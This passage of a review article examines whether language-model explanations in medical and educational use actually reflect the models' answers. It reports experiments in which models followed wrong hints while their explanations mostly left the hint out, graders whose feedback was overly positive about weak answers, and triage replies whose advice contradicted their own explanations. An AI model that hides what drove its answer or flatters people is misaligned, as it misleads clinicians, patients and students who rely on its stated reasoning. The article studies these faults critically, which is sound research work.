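The other two steps can hide each other's influence. Suppose the model can recognise the syndrome from either the hair or the blood cells:

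| What the model can see | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Silver hair and abnormal blood cells | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
| Abnormal blood cells only | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
| Silver hair only | Chediak-Higashi syndrome |
| Neither | Another disorder |

When either of two findings is enough to support the answer, removing only one doesn't change it, so the test counts neither step as causal. But the answer does depend on the findings, because removing both changes it. The test measures whether each step is necessary, and doctors often look for several findings so that the diagnosis doesn't depend on any single one. A well-supported diagnosis can therefore get a lower score than a weakly supported one.

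In their review of the field, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) object that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or repeated information still available to the model. Afolabi and colleagues themselves describe their figure as a lower bound. The objection applies equally to the CFS.

One remedy is to remove all the cited evidence together. *SAE-Audit* (2026) did this with written plans for clinical trials. A model had to predict, for example, whether a trial would be completed, and quote up to five pieces of evidence from the plan. For 37% of the plans, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability after the researchers deleted all the evidence it had quoted. This is stronger evidence of idle explanations, because no other quotation remains to supply the same information. However, uncited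 passages may contain the same facts. The two language models in the study also produced quotations that did not appear in the plan 16% to 19% of the time, and deleting an invented quotation leaves the plan unchanged.

### How did hints and the order of the options affect the answers?

Afolabi and colleagues also added a hint to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". When the hint was right, the models chose the correct answer 99% to 100% of the time. The table shows the results for wrong hints.

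| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed subtle mentions. Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

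A model that follows such a blunt hint may simply be treating it as an instruction. Its explanation is still misleading if it argues for B on clinical grounds and leaves out the hint. In a hospital, a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could have a similar effect, and a doctor who read only the model's explanation might mistake it for an independent second opinion.

The order of the options had little effect. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question whose correct answer was elsewhere. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answer, but it had hardly influenced the models' choices. The researchers suggest that newer models may resist this bias better, or that MedQA questions are too straightforward to reveal it.

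### Do patients trust the replies that doctors rate highly?

In another part of the study, the three models answered 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Rated by | Quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
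| Doctors | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople | Clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Laypeople | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy among the three models, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. For Gemini, laypeople tended to trust a reply more when doctors rated it more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but this relationship was very weak for Claude (0.12) and ChatGPT (0.03). For ChatGPT, the replies that doctors found more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

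Trust correlated more closely with logical consistency, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude. This broadly fits the experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which ordinary readers noticed contradictions more readily than false answers. The panels were small, the raters agreed only moderately, and the researchers calculated 45 correlations, so some of the stronger ones may be due to chance.

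The doctors in Afolabi and colleagues' study saw only the finished replies and couldn't know what had produced them. They were therefore rating the quality of the replies, although the researchers describe the scores as assessments of faithfulness.

### What if every answer agrees and is wrong?

Some medical systems sample several answers from a model and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examined one that samples eight answers, each with an explanation. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on 746 MedQA questions (59% of the total), and they were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). The share of unanimous answers that were wrong was 6.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model of the same size, and 79.0% for Qwen3-8B on MedXpertQA, a much harder set of questions.

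Wang and colleagues expected explanations to agree more when the answer was based on knowledge than when it was based on a shared misconception. A program extracted each explanation's concluding claim, and an entailment classifier estimated how strongly each claim supported each of the others. For each pair of claims, the researchers kept the lower of the two scores, one for each direction, then averaged these over all 28 pairs.

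They measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong unanimous answer, the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The score reached 0.587, which is too weak for a doctor to rely on. The explanations behind the right answer agreed more closely in only about 59 of every 100 such pairs.

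How the program picked out claims may partly explain this result. In the researchers' example, it extracted the claim that option C best describes what a certain antibody does. Eight explanations could all end with that claim and each give a different reason for it.

Challenging the answer worked somewhat better. The system searched medical texts for evidence against the unanimous answer, then had the model answer eight more times with that evidence. The majority answer changed in 14.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 4.2% of cases where it was right. When the researchers gave the same challenge without documents, the majority answer never changed, and irrelevant documents changed it in only 1.0% of cases where the original was wrong. The content of the evidence therefore seems to have caused the changes.

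The challenge overturned about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and missed the other 86. It also overturned about 27 right answers, because there were many more right answers to begin with, so about two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. The researchers then combined the challenge with the agreement score and let the system decline to answer when the combined score was low. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and passed the rest to a clinician, which reduced the error rate among its answers from 13.4% to 9.0%.

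### What remains untested in clinical use?

Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that success on exam questions only weakly predicts success on real clinical cases, and that the ranking of models can reverse between the two. Exam questions contain the relevant facts and have one correct answer, which is listed among the options. The percentages for MedQA are therefore poor estimates of how often a model would give misleading reasons in a clinic.

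A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, came closer to everyday use, though it used written cases, not real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues presented 60 cases under 16 conditions, and the product underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Its explanations often identified the danger. In an asthma case described in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the product named early signs of respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait. The advice contradicted the explanation, much as a grade of 1 out of 2 contradicts a comment crediting "both causes", and a patient who doesn't know what respiratory failure means could easily miss the contradiction.

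The study appeared in February 2026, weeks after the product's launch, according to NDTV. Newer models have done better on different questions, about breathing problems, but may still have the same fault. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 44 of 50 high-risk replies but recommended an acceptable level of urgency in only 42. So at least two replies recognised every sign but did not recommend an acceptable level of urgency. The same calculation gives at least three such replies each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1.

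Tests are most lacking on free-text notes and on patients followed over time. Jiang and colleagues looked for ways to score six aspects of clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the least developed. They identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed. A single reviewer did the screening without keeping a full record of the searches, and the count is too low, since *Walk the Talk?* had already removed facts from medical exam questions. But those tests also used exam questions, so they don't fill the gap on notes and patients followed over time.

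*GLoC-EHR* (2026) is an early attempt to test explanations using hospital records. A model lists findings from a patient's record and predicts an outcome. The researchers also hid the record and had the model predict from its list alone. Training that rewarded well-supported findings improved the predictions made from the list alone, without detectably changing accuracy when the record was visible. Such a test can show that the listed findings are informative, but not that the model relies on them when it can see the whole record.

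Explanations can also go wrong when a later entry in a patient's record replaces an earlier one. Suppose a note from Monday records normal kidney function, and a blood test on Thursday shows a decline. A model correctly recommends a reduced dose of an antibiotic but cites Monday's result, which supports the full dose. Jiang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a model recognises that one entry has replaced another.

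A hospital could test this by removing Thursday's result and checking whether the recommended dose goes back up. It would have to remove every copy, because doctors often repeat results in later notes and discharge letters, and one remaining copy could keep the dose from changing and make the result look irrelevant. Under the FDA's guidance, clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, but a clinician who checked this explanation against Monday's note would find that they matched.

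## What have tests of educational explanations found?

A model used in a school may explain a student's mark or the subject itself. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), an explanation of a mark should trace the score to the rubric and account for the credit the student earned and missed. A tester can compare this explanation with the mark, as in the example where the explanation credited the student with "both causes" but the mark was 1 out of 2. An explanation of the subject comes with no mark, so the tester has to compare it with the model's other answers on the same topic.

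Most research on automatic marking does neither, and instead compares the model's marks with those of human graders. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that models scored Estonian essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. The scores could be that good even if every explanation contradicted its score. A good correlation with human graders also doesn't guarantee fair marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

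Two studies did check models' explanations against their own labels or answers. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations of a model that assesses spoken English with the labels it gave. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tested whether models could answer questions drawn from their own explanations of a subject.

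### Friendly comments on weak answers

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) studied 3,041 answers from a software engineering course at a Spanish university. Instructors had graded each answer from 0 to 10 and written a comment. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had done the same without seeing the instructors' grades. The models' grades correlated with the instructors' at about 0.8, but the researchers found three ways in which the feedback offered less than it appeared to.

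Each model gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. For Qwen, the other two sub-scores accounted for about 98% of the variation in coverage. A student with a low terminology score might study definitions when the score only reflected a weak answer overall. Some of the overlap may be real, since students who cover a topic well probably also reason about it well. The instructors gave only one grade, so the study can't show whether their sub-scores would have overlapped less. *LLM Judges as Raters* also leaves open whether models' sub-scores overlap more than those of trained humans, but it found that asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect.

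The other two discrepancies are that the models rarely pointed out misconceptions and that their tone stayed positive even for poor answers. The table compares comments on all answers with comments on answers that instructors graded 0 to 2. A program scored each comment's tone from −1 to 1 based on its emotional words.

| Feature of the comment | Instructors, all answers | Models, all answers | Instructors, grades 0–2 | Models, grades 0–2 |
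|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains praise | 63.7% | 78.1% to 87.1% | 22.6% | 47% to 57% |
| Points out a misconception | 15.0% | 4.8% to 7.4% | 31.5% | 5% to 7% |
| Suggests an improvement | 15.8% | 74.6% to 92.0% | 3.3% | 60% to 77% |
| Average tone | 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.17 to 0.26 |

Zhao and colleagues call the models' tone "uniformly positive", which is a little too strong. The models gave the weakest answers less praise and used a less positive tone, though both measures stayed well above the instructors' levels. The gap in how often comments pointed out misconceptions is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers searched for words such as "incorrect" and may have missed comments that corrected a mistake gently. The models' comments were also less than half as long as the instructors', which left less room to diagnose mistakes.

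The study doesn't show that the comments contradict the models' own marks, because the table sorts the comments by the instructors' grades. Qwen marked 1.28 points higher than the instructors on average. If it gave 5 to an answer that an instructor had graded 2, a friendly comment might fit that mark. The public dataset includes the models' marks, so a researcher could sort the comments by those instead.

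### When is praise a contradiction?

Praise contradicts a low mark only if, under the rubric, it implies a higher mark. The table applies this test to comments a model might write beside a mark of 1 out of 2, when the rubric gives one point for each of two causes.

| Comment | Relation to the mark |
|---|---|
| "You clearly put effort into this" | Tact, because effort earns no points |
| "You rightly name the arms race" | Supports the mark, because it accounts for the one point |
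| "You explain the causes well" | Unclear, because it hints at full marks without saying how many causes the student named |
| "You name both causes" | Contradicts the mark |

The last comment is the only clear contradiction, but a program that scores tone would probably rate it as neutral because it contains no emotional words. The fault in the first and third comments is that neither tells the student why she lost a point. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) distinguishes advice on how to revise from the justification of a score. A school could ask a model for each separately, so that encouragement in the advice doesn't obscure the reasons for the mark.

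A model can also criticise a student's work but give it a generous mark. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a model identified the key error in a student's mathematics solution but gave more marks than the rubric allowed. The paper concludes that the model was better at finding errors than at applying the scoring rules. These two examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

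In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the exam board AQA to try to train a marking model to avoid this kind of fault. They tracked how the model's expected mark changed as it reasoned, which helped them find the steps where the reasoning went wrong. They then revised only those steps, using a checklist based on the rubric. On two collections of real student answers in several subjects, the resulting models outperformed models trained by standard methods.

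### Does a spoken-English assessor agree with its own labels?

Tone is a better test when the marks are words such as "Good" and "Bad". Parikh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to assess recordings of Mandarin speakers reading English sentences aloud. It gave each sentence one of five labels, from "Excellent" to "Worst", for accuracy, fluency and prosody (rhythm and intonation). It then labelled every word and sound, and finally wrote an explanation.

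Another language model classified each explanation as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers compared each classification with the assessor's accuracy label and with the human annotators' label.

| Accuracy label | Negative explanation | Neutral explanation | Positive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: negative | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Assessor: neutral | 10.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
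| Assessor: positive | 0.0% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| Humans: negative | 44.5% | 47.4% | 8.0% |
| Humans: neutral | 26.3% | 52.6% | 21.1% |
| Humans: positive | 2.1% | 18.0% | 79.9% |

No explanation had the opposite tone to the assessor's own label. But when humans had rated the speech as poor, 8% of the explanations were positive and nearly half were neutral. The same explanations therefore look far more contradictory when sorted by human judgement, as Zhao and colleagues sorted their comments. The researchers could extract an explanation and classify its tone for only 1,941 of the 2,500 recordings, so these figures may omit contradictions in the other replies.

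The explanations agreed much less with the assessor's own labels for individual words and sounds than with its labels for whole sentences. Comments on the accuracy, fluency or prosody of the whole sentence correlated with the labels at 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 for comments on particular words and 0.20 for comments on particular sounds. In one explanation, the word "troops" was said to have a slight error "in the second letter", which suggests that the model was using the spelling and not the audio.

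These correlations measure the consistency between an explanation and the labels beside it, although Parikh and colleagues describe them as a measure of faithfulness. The low figures are approximate because they rest on only 256 comparisons for words and 173 for sounds. A language model also picked out the comments, so its mistakes may account for some of the disagreement. The low correlations still matter because a learner needs to know which sound to practise. A reader who checked only whether a critical explanation accompanied a low label would miss this problem.

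### What does similarity to a human explanation miss?

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) compared seven models' explanations of marks with those of a certified exam rater. All seven models have since been superseded. The marks were for the work of 30 American undergraduates, who had each written an email in Chinese about climate change. A program turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the model's list and the rater's.

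The paper concludes that the explanations were consistently more similar when the model and the rater gave the same score, but its figures show the reverse for six of the seven models. Average similarity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed by one point. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 0.46 and 0.54. These differences may be due to chance, since most of the groups contained between 10 and 19 emails and one contained a single email. Even so, the figures do not support the conclusion that explanations are more similar when the scores match.

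The researchers prepared the texts in a way that made it harder to detect when two explanations discuss the same things but reach opposite verdicts. They deleted "student" and the common words on a standard list, which includes "not" and "both". This reduces "The student did not name both causes" to "name causes", and "The student named both causes" to "named causes". They also deleted all Chinese characters, including any phrase that a rater had quoted from the email as evidence.

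A school that used such a score to check its marking model could therefore approve an explanation that contradicts the teacher's. An entailment classifier or an LLM judge would work better, because it can tell a claim from its denial.

### Can a model pass a quiz on its own explanation?

A tutoring model might explain to a student that a trigger is not a cause, then include an assassination in a list of causes the next day. *Explain-Query-Test* looks for this kind of conflict in four steps:

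1. The model writes a detailed explanation of a concept.
2. It receives its explanation and writes multiple-choice questions based only on that text, along with the correct answers.
3. It rewords each question three times.
4. It answers all the versions without seeing the explanation, and a program compares its answers with the ones it wrote in step 2.

The model being tested does every step of this test except the comparison, whereas in some follow-up tests a person or a separate program works out the expected answer.

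In one example, GPT-4o explained graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. It wrote that the lines in a directed graph show one-way relationships. One of the ten options in its question was that these lines show two-way relationships, which contradicts the explanation. GPT-4o did not choose that option and chose exactly the five it had marked as correct.

One of those five was that graph theory includes complete graphs, in which a line joins every pair of points. The explanation printed in the paper doesn't mention complete graphs. If GPT-4o had left out that option, its answer would have differed from the answer key without contradicting the explanation. So an error in this test may come from a bad question.

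Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro took 20 concepts from each of 14 subject areas in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 405B and o1-preview on 5,600 questions each, or 20 per concept including rewordings. The models scored lower on their own questions than on the original exam, particularly in subjects such as biology and psychology, where their exam scores were high. The researchers give these results only in charts, one of which has axes running from about 50% to 90% accuracy for the exam and 30% to 70% for the models' own questions.

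They also measured whether rewording a question changed the answer:

stability = 1 − (number of different answers − 1) / number of answers.

If a model answers A, A, A and B to the four versions, the score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The averages ranged from 0.85 for Gemini to 0.97 for Claude. The paper states that the score is 0 when every answer is different, but the formula gives 0.25 for four different answers, so the averages slightly overstate the models' consistency. Even so, the models usually gave the same answer to all four versions, so instability is unlikely to explain most of the errors. The remaining possible causes are faulty questions, wrong answer keys and real conflicts between the models' explanations and their later answers.

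According to the abstract, the results correlate "strongly" with scores on the original exam, and the method can rank models without an outside test. The correlation was 0.361, which the results section more accurately calls moderate. One set of scores therefore accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other.

Developers have since replaced all five models. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer ones, but had them judge their own text rather than answer questions drawn from it, so the results can't show whether this gap has narrowed.

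A teacher could make the test more reliable by writing the questions herself from the tutor's explanation. She should also check the explanation against the textbook, because a tutor that teaches a mistake consistently can still get every question right.

### Predicting mistakes from the wording of an explanation

Two further studies used explanations for quality control, but neither shows that its method reliably catches contradictions. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers were doing when they spoke in mathematics lessons, such as "restating" (repeating a student's words) or "revoicing" (rephrasing them). The models wrote a short explanation for each label. The researchers then trained a simple program to predict from the words in the explanation whether the label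 matched the one human experts gave.

The best version of the program correctly judged 81.1% of 6,110 labels not used in training, with an F1 of 0.83. Based on the paper's figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 54% of the time. The recall of 85.4% is ambiguous because the paper describes it in one place as the share of wrong labels the program found and in another as the share of right labels it kept. If the second description is correct, the program caught only about 76% of the wrong labels.

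Explanations of right labels contained more words such as "because", while those of wrong labels contained more words such as "might". The program also learned which words suited which label. For example, "verbatim" in an explanation of "restating" suggested that the label was right, while "rephrase" suggested that it was wrong. One model explained its choice of "restating" by saying that the teacher repeated part of a student's answer while "changing the words", which contradicts the label's definition.

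So the program can catch some contradictions, but only incidentally, because it uses the words in an explanation without checking what the explanation claims. Flagging a wrong label would count equally as a success if the explanation were consistent with that label. The program also did badly on some categories, with an F1 of 0.46 for the version trained specifically to check labels for "getting students to relate to another's ideas". The overall result may be too high, because several models labelled the same remarks and the researchers split the labels at random. The program may therefore have been trained on one model's explanation of a remark and tested on another model's explanation of the same remark.

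### Reviewing feedback before students see it

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reviews a tutor model's comments on a student's assignment. The reviewer, originally called "Dean of LLM Tutors", assesses the comments on 16 points before the student sees them. If the comments fail, the tutor model has to write new ones.

Three of the 16 checks look for different kinds of false content:

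- The feedback conflicts with the assignment or the student's work. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gives an example in which a model claimed that a student had written "quartz" when the word wasn't in the answer.
- The feedback contradicts itself.
- The feedback conflicts with known facts.

Only the second check tests specifically for self-contradiction. It covers conflicts within the comments, so it might miss a comment that contradicts a separate mark.

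Three researchers manually assessed 200 pieces of feedback on invented computer science assignments modelled on real ones. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 of these assessments was the best reviewer overall. It agreed with the human assessments 79.8% of the time, compared with an average of 78.3% for the human coders in a separate trial. On the three checks for false content combined, its accuracy was 81.3%, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.36. When its prompt included examples, o3-pro did better on these checks, with an accuracy of 86.0% and a kappa of 0.43. However, the human coders were allowed to see o3-pro's verdicts while deciding, which may have raised its score.

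The pooled figures can't show how well any reviewer detects contradictions. Self-contradictory feedback was extremely rare in the study, so a reviewer that never reported a contradiction would have been right almost every time on that check. To test a reviewer, a university could take 100 consistent comments, insert a contradiction into half of them, and count how many contradictions it catches and how many unaltered comments it rejects.
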